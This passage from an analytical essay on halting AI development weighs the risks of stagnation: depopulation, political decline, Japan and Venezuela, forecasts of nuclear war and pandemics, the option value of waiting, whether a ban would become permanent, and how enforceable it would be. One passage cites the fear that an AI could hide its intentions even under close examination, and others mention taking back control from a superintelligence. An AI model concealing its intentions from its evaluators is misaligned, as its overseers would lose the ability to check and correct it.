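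Manheim expects existing AI to keep spreading disinformation and automating work after a halt, as people find new uses for it. He thinks even undoing the last five years of progress would do little to relieve the pressure on artists, writers and middle-class jobs. It would also remove productivity gains that could help pay for a universal basic income. These are serious social problems, but none is likely to end civilisation by itself, so they add little to the argument that a halted world would destroy itself.

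Existing models matter more to that argument if they help people make weapons. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh cites research suggesting that language models widen access to specialist biological knowledge and that biological design tools make the engineering easier. Governments can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A halt would at least let defenders study what the existing models can do, fix the weaknesses people can exploit with them, and build up stocks of vaccines and protective equipment without a much stronger model arriving every few months.

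Manheim describes a choice between two sets of risks and doesn't conclude that a halt is wrong. He thinks people can accept that stagnation is dangerous, and even that AI would solve important problems, but still disagree about whether to speed up, favour defensive technologies or shut AI development down.

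## Whether slow growth and shrinking populations lead to collapse

Stagnation ends in catastrophe only if something turns slow decline into collapse, meaning a large and lasting loss of population, output and institutions. Low birth rates might shrink humanity until it died out or could no longer run a modern economy. Stalled incomes might make politics so bitter that institutions failed. A pandemic or nuclear war might also strike during the stagnation.

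### How long depopulation would take

At a fertility rate of 1.5, each generation would be about 71% as large as the last, since replacement requires a rate of 2.1. The population would fall from eight billion to one billion in about 6.2 generations (ln 8/ln(1/0.714)), or nearly two centuries at thirty years per generation. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, and the time until only 5,000 people are left, a threshold some forecasters use for extinction.

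| Children per woman | Size of each generation relative to the last | Years from 8 billion to 1 billion | Years from 8 billion to 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.57 | 110 | 770 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 185 | 1,270 |
| 1.8 | 0.86 | 405 | 2,780 |

A large decline in population would start some decades from now. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) follows the UN's forecast to 2100 and then assumes that fertility everywhere moves gradually to a chosen level. If that level is 1.2 children per woman, as in East Asia today, world population falls to one billion in about 2340.

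A shrinking population might be in danger well before it falls to a few thousand people. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, calculate that at 1.5 children per woman, yearly births would fall below 10 million by 2345, for the first time since about 800 BC. They suggest that a population that small might be unable to support a complex economy, and might be wiped out by a threat that a larger one could survive.

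Jeff Kaufman is not persuaded that shrinking populations lead to collapse. In his blog post *Perpetually Declining Population?* (2023), he writes that ten million births a year would mean about 560 million people. That is roughly the world's population in 1600, when humanity was in no danger of dying out. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave 800,000 survivors out of eight billion, but 56,000 out of 560 million. The smaller population is worse off, but the difference matters for extinction only in a disaster of about that severity.

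Low fertility alone would cause extinction only if every group on Earth stayed below replacement for nearly eight centuries at 1.2 children per woman, or more than twelve at 1.5. Geruso and Spears cite an estimate of a 90% chance that world fertility will still be below replacement in 2300, but that covers only the beginning of the period required. They doubt that high-fertility groups such as the Amish will reverse the decline, because these groups are having fewer children than they used to and many of their children leave. One simulation they cite suggests that such a group would need about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. By then, at 1.5 children per woman, everyone else would number only about three million, which would be a terrible decline, but the group would have grown soon enough to prevent extinction.

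If birth rates recovered, the population would stop shrinking but would not return to its earlier size. In projections by Spears and colleagues, it stabilises at about eight billion if birth rates start returning towards replacement level in 2125, and at between two and four billion if they start in 2175.

### Hanson's argument that innovation and liberal culture fail first

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects a shrinking world to lose its ability to innovate long before it runs out of people. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. An economy that has shrunk to a fifth of its peak would therefore innovate at no more than a fifth of its peak rate. It would also lose economies of scale, since a factory that pays for itself with a billion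 customers might not with a hundred million.

He estimates how much progress is left in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. Suppose the economy doubles every D years until it peaks and then halves every H years. Everything it produces after the peak adds up to a finite amount, and an economy that had kept growing would have produced the same amount in

T = D · log₂(1 + H/D)

years. World output has doubled about every 24 years since 1980, and a fertility rate of 1.48 halves the population every 60 years. With those numbers, T is about 43 years. Hanson adds the 30 years he expects before the peak and concludes that people will see about 73 more years' worth of innovation, counted at the familiar pace. Jones's worked case gives a similar answer, since an eventual rise of 59% in productivity is what 46 years of growth at 1% would bring.

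A reader objected that a smaller population would slow innovation without ending it, but in Jones's model, total progress still has a ceiling if the population keeps shrinking. Hanson thinks human-level AI could prevent this if developers make it cheap enough before the population falls too far, and he warns that deliberately slowing AI makes that deadline harder to meet.

In *Stasis is illiberal*, Hanson also argues that societies become less liberal when innovation stops. He says elites everywhere would like to suppress rivals in government, business, religion and the press. Over the past few centuries, countries that let them do so innovated less and fell behind in trade and war, and fear of this pushed countries towards open competition. Once innovation stops, elites can censor critics and hand their positions to their children with little harm to their country. He cites Greece, Rome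 and declining Chinese dynasties as societies that became less liberal as they shrank.

Rome is a poor example because the republic gave way to one-man rule in the first century BC, while the empire was still expanding and some two centuries before its population began to fall. A commenter on the post also suggested that freedom causes innovation more than innovation causes freedom. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) finds that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% in the long run, which supports that direction. Countries would still have reasons to compete even with little innovation. If every country were short of young workers, those that treated immigrants and their own citizens badly would lose people to the others.

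Hanson doesn't predict extinction, because he expects groups with large families and little contact with outsiders to take over before that could happen. In *The insular fertile future*, he calculates that humanity would take about 1,600 years to die out if its population halved every two generations. He writes in *Bow To Our Future Overlords* that the Amish have doubled every two decades for more than a century. They number about 400,000 today and would reach a billion in some 225 years at that pace. This is far quicker than the seven centuries in the simulation, mainly because it assumes that their children keep staying and having large families. One of Hanson's readers objected that hundreds of millions of people can't all live on small farms, and that moving to cities would expose the Amish to the culture they avoid.

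If Hanson is right, the collapse would take several centuries and consist of people who reject much modern technology replacing those who depend on it. It would be an existential catastrophe only if the descendants of those who reject the technology never came to accept it. Hanson does see one way it could end in extinction, if today's dominant culture suppresses the high-fertility groups while it still can.

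### Whether growth keeps politics tolerant

Slow growth could damage politics long before populations shrink. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argues that rising living standards make people more tolerant, more generous to the poor and more committed to democracy. People judge how well they are doing against their own past and against those around them. They mind less if others catch up when most people are better off than they used to be, but when incomes stall, they can feel they are getting ahead only by staying above somebody else.

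On this account, even a rich country is in danger if it stops growing. Friedman's evidence is mostly historical. In the United States, farm incomes slumped in the late nineteenth century as southern states wrote segregation into law, and the civil rights laws of the 1960s came during a long boom. His main counterexample is the Great Depression, which brought the New Deal instead of a turn against minorities and the poor.

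Broader data partly support him. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) covers more than 800 elections in 20 rich democracies since 1870 and finds that far-right parties' share of the vote rises by about 30% after a financial crisis. Ordinary recessions have no such effect. This suggests that sudden losses and bank bailouts make voters angrier than slow growth does. A halt to AI would more plausibly cause a financial crisis at the start, when investment collapsed, than later.

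Other evidence suggests that democracy's survival depends more on the level of income than on its growth. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (Przeworski, Alvarez and colleagues, 1996) covered 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. Democracies with incomes below $1,000 a person lasted about eight years on average, while none fell in a country with an income above about $6,000, or roughly $18,000 in today's money. Since then, Turkey's elected government has severely eroded democracy at a higher income than that. Still, if the finding broadly holds, a world that stopped growing after most countries had passed this level could remain fairly democratic. India and most of Africa have not reached it, so catch-up growth there matters for democracy as well as for living standards.

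Growth doesn't guarantee tolerance either. China's income per person rose about tenfold in the three decades after 1990, but the country did not become democratic. By most indices, democracy in India weakened during some of the country's fastest growth.

### Japan and Venezuela

Japan is the best available test of what stagnation does to a rich country. After decades of very rapid growth, its income per person grew by only about 0.8% a year between 1991 and 2019. Its fertility rate fell to around 1.3 or 1.4, as Asia Times reports, and has since dropped below 1.2. The population peaked at about 128 million in 2008 and is now around 123 million, and 29% of people are 65 or over.

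Slow growth and a shrinking population have not led to collapse in Japan. Unemployment never rose above about 5.5%, life expectancy is around 84 years, the murder rate is among the lowest in the world, and governments still change hands peacefully. But the country has built up public debt of more than twice its yearly output, and suicides rose sharply in the late 1990s before declining again. An anti-immigration party made large gains in the 2025 upper house election, as Friedman might have predicted, though similar parties have done better in faster-growing countries.

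Much of Japan's slow growth also reflects the falling share of people of working age. *The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2023) finds that output per working-age adult rose by 31.9% in Japan between 1998 and 2019, slightly more than the 29.5% in the United States. But Japan, like South Korea, could draw on ideas from other countries, which would be impossible if the whole world stagnated. The world could also become much older than Japan, which had about one person over 65 for every two of working age in 2019. Spears and colleagues project that a global fertility rate of 1.2 would lead to three for every two, unless people retire later. Nobody knows whether a democracy can manage with that ratio.

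Venezuela's economy shrank by about three quarters between 2013 and 2021, one of the deepest peacetime contractions on record. The central bank reported that prices rose by more than 100,000% in 2018, and nearly eight million of the country's roughly 30 million people have left. The causes were very different from those in Alexander's account. Oil brought in about 95% of export earnings, and its price fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016.

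Venezuela's government had borrowed heavily during the oil boom instead of saving, and its price controls and seizures of private firms had badly damaged other industries. It had also fired some 18,000 employees of the state oil company after a strike in 2002 and 2003. Oil production fell from about three million barrels a day in the late 1990s to about half a million in 2020. American sanctions worsened the last part of the decline. During this time, fertility was above replacement and technology was advancing in the rest of the world.

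However, Venezuela's income per person had peaked in the late 1970s and was lower twenty years later, when voters elected Hugo Chávez to overturn the existing order. Long stagnation may well have made them willing to take that risk. Japan's voters were much richer when growth slowed, their incomes kept rising slightly, and no single export paid for their government. So stagnation can help bring a destructive government to power, but in Venezuela that government's policies and its dependence on oil caused most of the damage.

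A global version of Venezuela's crisis would be harder to bring about, because many governments would have to make ruinous mistakes at about the same time. Venezuela also had neighbours that took in most of the people who left. Its economy had begun to grow again by 2022.

### How often societies have collapsed and recovered

States fall often. In a 2019 article for the BBC, the researcher Luke Kemp found that 87 ancient civilisations lasted 336 years on average. *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk of ending for 324 premodern states rose over about their first two centuries and then levelled off. Many of these endings were only conquests or changes of dynasty, after which farmers lived much as before.

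Peter Turchin, who studies history with statistical methods, argues in *End Times* (2023) that crises come from falling living standards for ordinary people combined with too many ambitious people competing for too few elite positions. Lack of growth could plausibly produce both causes. Falling population works against them, since scarce workers can demand higher wages, as they did in much of western Europe after the Black Death. Of about a hundred past crises Turchin examined, three quarters led to revolution or civil war and 60% ended with the state conquered or broken up. These figures cover only societies already in crisis, so they don't show how likely a stagnant society is to enter one.

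Societies have recovered from past collapses, though usually slowly. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans, and the population took roughly two centuries to return to its earlier level. Greece lost writing after about 1200 BC and regained it some four centuries later. The city of Rome shrank from around a million people to a few tens of thousands and didn't reach a million again until the twentieth century, though other cities had passed that size long before. No collapse in recorded history was global, so people elsewhere always kept the knowledge that the fallen society had lost.

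The philosopher William MacAskill uses this record in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that civilisation would probably recover even from a catastrophe that killed 99% of people. Eighty million would survive, along with libraries, tools and domesticated crops. He worries more about whether the survivors could industrialise again after earlier generations had burned the easily mined coal. Collapse may also harm modern societies more than it harmed ancient ones, because most people no longer grow their own food and nearly every country depends on the same trade and power systems.

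MacAskill treats stagnation as a danger in its own right. He compares humanity to a climber partway up a cliff without a rope, who will tire and fall by staying put and is safe only at the top. Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, he fears that growth will stop when people can already make terrible weapons but can't yet defend against them. He doubts that stagnation would last forever, because only one society needs to develop a culture that favours progress, and over a long enough time one probably would. If the world had merged into a single culture, the wait could be much longer. A worldwide ban raises the same problem, because it is meant to stop any one society from going ahead.

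### Forecasts of pandemics and nuclear war

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament in 2022 to estimate dangers of this kind. It recruited 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar explains in a summary of the results that the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

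The median superforecaster gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, and the median nuclear specialist gave them 8%. For comparison, the Second World War killed about 3% of the world's people. The table also lists the extinction forecasts and Toby Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*, which cover any permanent loss of humanity's potential.

| Forecast | Nuclear weapons | Pandemics |
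|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 1.8% |
| Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Specialists: extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 1% |
| Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | 0.1% | 3.3% |

The groups differ more about extinction than about catastrophe. Much of the nuclear disagreement is about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Several forecasters thought that people in the southern hemisphere or on remote islands would survive even a very large war. Only seven pandemic specialists completed the final survey, and the organisers had deliberately recruited some people who worried about existential risk, according to Williams. Their median is therefore weak evidence of what the field believes.

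*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument hardly changed either side's views. Later events haven't shown whom to trust. After 38 of the shorter-term questions had been settled, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between people's accuracy on those questions and their views about long-term risk. Superforecasters had badly underestimated progress in AI, but that is little evidence of how well they judge war.

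In a larger survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median was 5% among specialists and 1% among superforecasters. If those rates continued for a century, the chances would be about 23% and 5%. Ten million deaths would be horrifying, but they are about a tenth of one percent of humanity. In a 2005 survey of specialists that Williams and colleagues cite, the median forecast was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere within ten years. None occurred, but that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because it implied an 80% chance of no attack.

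Alexander's guesses imply a 29% chance per century that people destroy themselves with bioweapons or nuclear weapons. Ord's estimates for pandemics and nuclear war total about 3.4%. The specialists' median estimates for extinction total about 1.6%, and the superforecasters' total less than 0.1%. Alexander may have been counting the end of civilisation as well as extinction, which would explain some of the difference. But 29% is also well above the superforecasters' combined 6% for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

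### Whether stagnation makes these disasters more likely

Stagnation allows more time for wars and disease outbreaks before people develop better defences, but it is less clear that it would raise the danger in any given year. The people Williams and colleagues surveyed were concerned about fighting between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the weakening of arms control. A world without much innovation would produce less new military technology, and the other concerns depend mainly on diplomacy. The median specialist thought that six feasible policies, including a secure crisis network for leaders, would together halve the risk, and none of these policies requires economic growth or better AI.

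Some evidence suggests that economic trouble causes wars. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) studied 41 African countries and found that a drop of five percentage points in growth raised the likelihood of civil conflict in the following year by about half. These were poor farming countries hit by drought, so the result is weak evidence about nuclear powers that grow slowly. An ageing population may even make those powers more cautious, because they have fewer young men to send to war and more pensions to pay.

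The risk from pandemics depends on whether the world stagnates or declines. Forecasters in the tournament noted that past outbreaks suggest a 20–24% chance that some disease kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100. Most of them gave a lower figure because of vaccines, antibiotics and better public health. A stagnant world would keep these protections, although bacteria would continue to develop resistance to existing antibiotics. A world with failing institutions could lose them, and its risk might rise back towards the historical rate. Political decline could therefore be dangerous mainly because it leaves people more vulnerable to other threats.

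Halting AI would also directly affect the risk of engineered pandemics. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists and 22 other forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. A model had already matched such a team by 2025, so a halt that keeps existing models in use would leave much of this added risk in place. The specialists thought safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, both of which governments could require during a halt, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

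### How far the evidence supports a 50% risk

War and pandemics are the best-supported ways a halted world could suffer a catastrophe within a century, because they don't require a long chain of social causes and several groups have estimated their risks with some care. Extending the nuclear specialists' estimate of 8% and the superforecasters' estimate of 1.8% for pandemics to a full hundred years gives about a 12% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Both groups assumed that AI would keep advancing, so the true figure for a halted world could be higher or lower. Most such disasters would leave survivors who could rebuild.

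If social decline is independent of the other 12% risk, it would need a 43% chance of its own to bring the total to 50%, because 1 − 0.88 × 0.57 is about 0.5. Falling birth rates can't contribute much of that so soon, since the UN expects more people in 2100 than there are now. Political breakdown would have to account for nearly all of the 43%, and the evidence for that is a disputed theory, one country ruined largely by its own government, and a record of ancient states that fell and were replaced. Japan's experience is evidence against such a breakdown. Alexander's own 2026 guess for social decline implies 16% a century, which would make the total about 26%.

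A 50% chance of heading "towards Venezuela" is easier to defend if the phrase means only that population and total output will be falling a hundred years from now. That is quite likely if fertility stays where it is and machines don't replace the missing workers. But total output can fall without the average person getting poorer, and *Low fertility is a degrowth paradise*, an EA Forum post, predicts this kind of gentle decline. The post warns that people who never face a crisis may never act to reverse the decline.

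## Whether a halt could be reversed and what it would foreclose

People could lift a halt if they decided it was a mistake, but they could not undo extinction or easily take back control from a superintelligence. This is one of the best arguments for stopping AI while its dangers are poorly understood. The argument holds only if people would be able and willing to lift the halt later.

### Why it pays to keep a choice open

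Economists developed the general argument by studying decisions about wild land. A planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their average will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner doesn't mind taking risks. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, both reached roughly this conclusion. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

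Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming now or decide in ten years. Farmland is worth 20 over the next ten years and 80 after that. The standing forest is worth 10 over the next ten years. After that, it is worth 200 if biologists find valuable species there (a 30% chance) and 20 if they don't.

| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 20 + 80 = 100 |
| Preserve it forever | 10 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 20 = 84 |
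| Wait ten years, then choose | 10 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 80 = 126 |

A planner who only compares clearing now with preserving forever will clear the forest. Waiting is better than either, because the government can keep the forest if it proves valuable and farm the land if it doesn't. If nobody could learn anything in those ten years, waiting would be worth only 10 + 80 = 90. The remaining 36 is the option value, which economists often call quasi-option value. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the option to postpone a decision is valuable only because people learn while they wait.

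Launching superintelligence is like clearing a forest, a permanent halt is like committing to preserve it forever, and a reversible halt is like waiting to decide. OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows that waiting is always better than committing to preservation if there is some chance that clearing the forest will later look worthwhile. So the argument for a halt over an immediate launch also favours a reversible halt over a permanent one.

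The option value argument doesn't show that waiting is always right. As Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher themselves said that an irreversible step can be worth taking. Waiting can also have irreversible costs. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where delay might avoid spending that governments could never recover but also allows warming that they could never reverse. During a halt, people would go on dying of diseases that AI might have cured, and a war or pandemic could end civilisation before anyone lifted the ban.

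The case for waiting is also weaker if people can learn only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. If researchers can discover how superintelligence behaves only by building something close to it, they will learn less during a halt. But they can learn a good deal from the models they have. In 2023, the few alignment researchers Alexander asked said they still had plenty to study in GPT-4, and today's models give them much more.

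Waiting to learn more about the risk also helps only if the findings could change the decision. A longtermist who thinks a permanently halted world would achieve almost nothing would rather launch at a 40% risk than never launch. Learning whether the risk is 10% or 40% wouldn't change that person's decision, so waiting would help only if researchers found ways to make the launch safer.

### How a temporary ban could become permanent

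Barnett argued in 2023 that a temporary pause could turn into an indefinite ban. He thought there was a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might ban it outright, as many have banned human cloning, or keep extending a short pause. Regulators might also make the rules so strict that nobody could comply.

His clearest example of a pause that became permanent is in Germany. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government shut its oldest nuclear reactors for what it said would be three months. They never reopened, and the country's last reactors closed in 2023. But the moratorium revived an existing plan. An earlier German government had already decided to phase out nuclear power, and the closures had only been postponed in 2010.

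Barnett also cites the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to a 1963 treaty banning all but underground tests. This is a poor example of a pause becoming permanent, because the moratorium collapsed before the treaty was signed. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the nuclear powers set off more bombs in 1962 than in any other year.

Other moratoriums ended quickly, as Barnett acknowledges. Biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them within a couple of years under safety rules. In 2014, the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted that pause in 2017. In both cases, officials and scientists could agree on precautions they considered good enough.

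Barnett doubts that this would happen with AI. Many people fear that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination, and he knows of no way to prove that a new system is safe. If the law requires proof, he thinks developers might be unable to provide it for decades or even centuries. Others would want to keep the ban for other reasons, such as protecting jobs or avoiding a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended.

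Local politics offers some support for his view. Kober, a former New York City planner, recalls in *Here's What's Wrong With Biden Extending the Eviction Freeze* that his department resisted moratoriums on unpopular kinds of building because officials knew politicians would extend them repeatedly until a court intervened. If all the major powers supported a ban on AI, no court would have the authority to end it worldwide.

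Alexander compares a halt to housing in California, which regulators have made very hard to build without anyone banning it. This suggests that a halt could last without much planning. Barnett answered that when the Supreme Court upheld zoning in the 1920s, people worried that it would greatly expand government power, and that they were right. He also thinks housing is a misleading precedent because a housing ban can have exceptions. San Francisco can stop a block of flats from being built there even if Zurich allows one, but a US ban on AI achieves little if someone can train the same model in Switzerland.

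This is a good reason to think a ban on AI would be harder to maintain than a ban on housing. It is also a reason to doubt that an AI ban would become permanent by accident, since a single large country could end it by leaving. California's housing rules have not proved permanent either. In 2025 the state exempted most new housing in built-up areas from its main environmental law, passed in 1970.

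The same debate persuaded David Manheim that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but not that governments would keep a policy indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant. American Prohibition supports his doubt. It lasted less than fourteen years, even though it was in the Constitution and therefore very hard to repeal.

However, people may never agree that a ban on AI has become pointless. Workers whose jobs it protects would have a strong interest in keeping it, much as homeowners have an interest in housing shortages. Manheim's proposal partly avoids this problem because it would permit any system that developers could show to be safe. How much this helps depends on the standard of proof, which is Barnett's concern.

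Bostrom suggests that a halt could also go on indefinitely because leaders might keep postponing the launch of superintelligence when the planned date arrived, as a swimmer puts off getting into cold water. Even if nobody procrastinated, the people in charge might always be healthy and middle-aged, with decades left to live and little reason to hurry. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but an international body with broad discretion over timing would face less competition.

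Even a modest chance of permanence can outweigh the benefit of waiting for someone who cares mainly about the long-run future. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of destroying that future if developers launch it now, and a 5% chance that something else destroys it during a halt of several decades. If people are certain to lift the halt, waiting is better as long as research lowers the risk from AI to less than about 16%. With a 10% chance that they never lift it, research has to lower the risk to about 6%. With a 20% chance, launching now is better even if research would eliminate the risk entirely, because 0.95 × 0.8 is only 0.76. (This assumes that a world that never lifts the halt achieves almost nothing of long-run value, which the defenders of ordinary human life deny.)

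### Other ways a pause could go wrong

Several of the dangers Bostrom lists would make a halt fail rather than last too long. If governments pause too early, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Researchers may move to less cautious countries or work in secret. A national security exemption could shift AI development into military programmes, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work. Countries might also cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating.

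Other items on the list are harms that a halt could cause while it was in force. Companies might spend their effort on paperwork that does nothing for safety. A recession could make people see the world as a fight over a fixed amount of wealth. Campaigning for a pause could also polarise politics so much that legislatures could no longer pass careful safety laws.

The chance of a pause becoming permanent depends on who imposes it, and Bostrom compares three cases.

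| Kind of pause | What would end it | Risk that it becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer delays on its own | Competitors catch up | Low |
| One government imposes a moratorium | The government changes its policy | Higher, especially if campaigners have made superintelligence taboo |
| Countries agree on a worldwide ban | The countries agree to lift it, or one breaks away | Highest, since AI could not advance anywhere else |

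A delay by the leading developer alone is the easiest to reverse but also the shortest, since its lead is only a few months. A worldwide ban can last long enough for researchers to make real progress, but the inspections that stop countries from cheating also make it hard for any of them to leave. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period.

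An expiry date would help keep a longer halt reversible. If a treaty lapsed every ten years unless its members voted to renew it, those who wanted to continue the halt would have to keep making their case. Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty instead continues until every member agrees to change it. Their design is safer if AI is almost certain to kill everyone, because a treaty that expires could lapse during a dispute between members unrelated to AI.

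### What people could lose before lifting a halt

Repealing a ban would make AI development legal again, but people might no longer have the skills, factories or desire to resume it. Engineers learn much of what they know by working together, and little of it is written down. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the government no longer knew how to make a material used in nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records from the 1980s and nearly all the experts had retired or left. The government eventually worked out how to make it again, after delays and at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

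Georgia's Vogtle nuclear plant had similar trouble. When construction of its two newest reactors began, American companies had hardly started a new reactor in thirty years. The project finished about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because suppliers and workers lacked experience.

AI researchers would probably lose less than these engineers did. Thousands of papers and a lot of code are public, and if existing models stayed in use, new researchers could use them to learn how to build their successors. Companies would still need people who could run a very large training project, but the first developers learned to do that within a few years.

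Losing the ability to make advanced chips would be more serious, because so few companies have it. An ordinary halt wouldn't cause this, since the same factories would still have customers for phone and laptop chips. A strict limit on chipmaking could cause it if the limit lasted until the equipment wore out and the specialists retired.

Such a limit would at least reduce the danger of a sudden jump when the halt ended, because people would have to rebuild the chip industry first. A halt is therefore unlikely to cause both problems at once.

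People might also stop wanting more advanced AI. Barnett suggests that after centuries under a ban, they could come to see unchanging technology as natural and desirable. He points out that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification, as evidence that politics can shape a culture for a long time. However, later generations might also reject advanced AI because they have considered the matter carefully and prefer the life they have. That would be harder to call a mistake, although a longtermist would still count it as an enormous loss.

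Population decline would matter only after a very long halt. When Intel introduced the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, the world had about 3.8 billion people, and only a minority lived in countries that could make one. If world population peaks at nine billion in 2056 and then falls by 1% a year, it will not drop to 3.8 billion until about 2140. People would be much older on average by then, but they would also have better tools. Plenty of people would be left to resume the work after a halt of fifty years, but there might not be enough after five hundred.

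### How long a ban could hold

A ban gets harder to enforce as computers and training methods improve. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. He also cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million after a 1,000-fold fall in price and $1,000 after a million-fold fall.

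The table shows how long these falls would take, assuming that without a halt, chip prices halve every two and a half years and training methods improve as fast as they did in computer vision.

| Rate of progress | Time for a 1,000-fold fall | Time for a million-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 6 years | 12 years |
| Training methods improve a quarter as fast | 14 years | 27 years |
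| The same, and chips stop improving | 30 years | 60 years |
| Both improve a tenth as fast | 58 years | 115 years |

Slowing progress in chips would probably slow progress in training methods too, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much this would affect AI capabilities. They use METR's measure of AI ability, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI can complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025, this time doubled about every seven months.

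In their model, task length depends on A · C, where C is the computing power used for training and A is the efficiency of the training methods. Methods improve at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

where E is the computing power used for experiments, λ measures how much those experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Growth in task length is then proportional to growth in computing power, so halving one halves the other.

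Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues project that an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the earlier trend suggests. Slower growth in spending would cause these delays even without a ban.

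The model doesn't cover a complete freeze, but its equation implies that methods would keep improving, though ever more slowly, if the computing power used for experiments stopped growing. The model assumes that progress depends on computing power rather than on the number or skill of researchers, which rules out AI that rapidly speeds up its own development through better software. If existing AI systems can do much of the research, a halt on chips might delay progress less than the model predicts.

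The timing of a halt also matters. In one run of the AI Futures Project's model, AI that can fully automate coding arrives in 2030 by default. Freezing the growth of computing power at the start of 2027 delays it until 2039, but a freeze at the start of 2029 delays it only until March 2031, because by 2029 developers would already have most of the computing power they needed.

In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander estimates that a good slowdown could gain 20 to 50 years. In his preferred version, the United States and China would monitor each other's data centres and let training continue at a slow, agreed rate, so that researchers could test each generation of models thoroughly. He is less optimistic about a complete stop, because technology would eventually let small groups outside the two governments' control race ahead. He gives a 40% chance that the two countries agree on a well-designed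 pause before AI becomes too powerful to stop. He thinks the United States would have only a 15% chance of success if it tried to negotiate one today.

His range is plausible if a halt greatly slows both chips and training methods. Barnett gives a reason to doubt that a halt could last much longer. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs roughly 10²⁴ in its first thirty years. This suggests that some method could train a human-level AI with about that much computation, which cost around $1 million in 2023. MIRI's draft agreement also sets its ceiling at 10²⁴ operations, so a ban on larger runs might not prevent human-level AI forever. But nobody knows such a method, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain, so finding one could take a very long time.

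### Whether enforcement would need a police state

Barnett thinks keeping a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he says he is uncertain. Governments can't even agree to eliminate tax havens, and a country that broke a ban on AI might gain far more than a tax haven does. People can also improve training methods with small experiments and publish their ideas, so preventing such progress would mean policing ordinary research and speech.

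Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that governments probably can't establish a working global pause, and that enforcing one would raise the risk of permanent tyranny too much. In the comments, she put that risk at 30–40% if the pause worked, and the risk of catastrophe from a technical alignment failure at 1–2%. Her conclusion follows easily from those numbers, but someone who thinks AI is much more dangerous could accept her estimate of tyranny and still prefer the pause. Barnett himself would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent.

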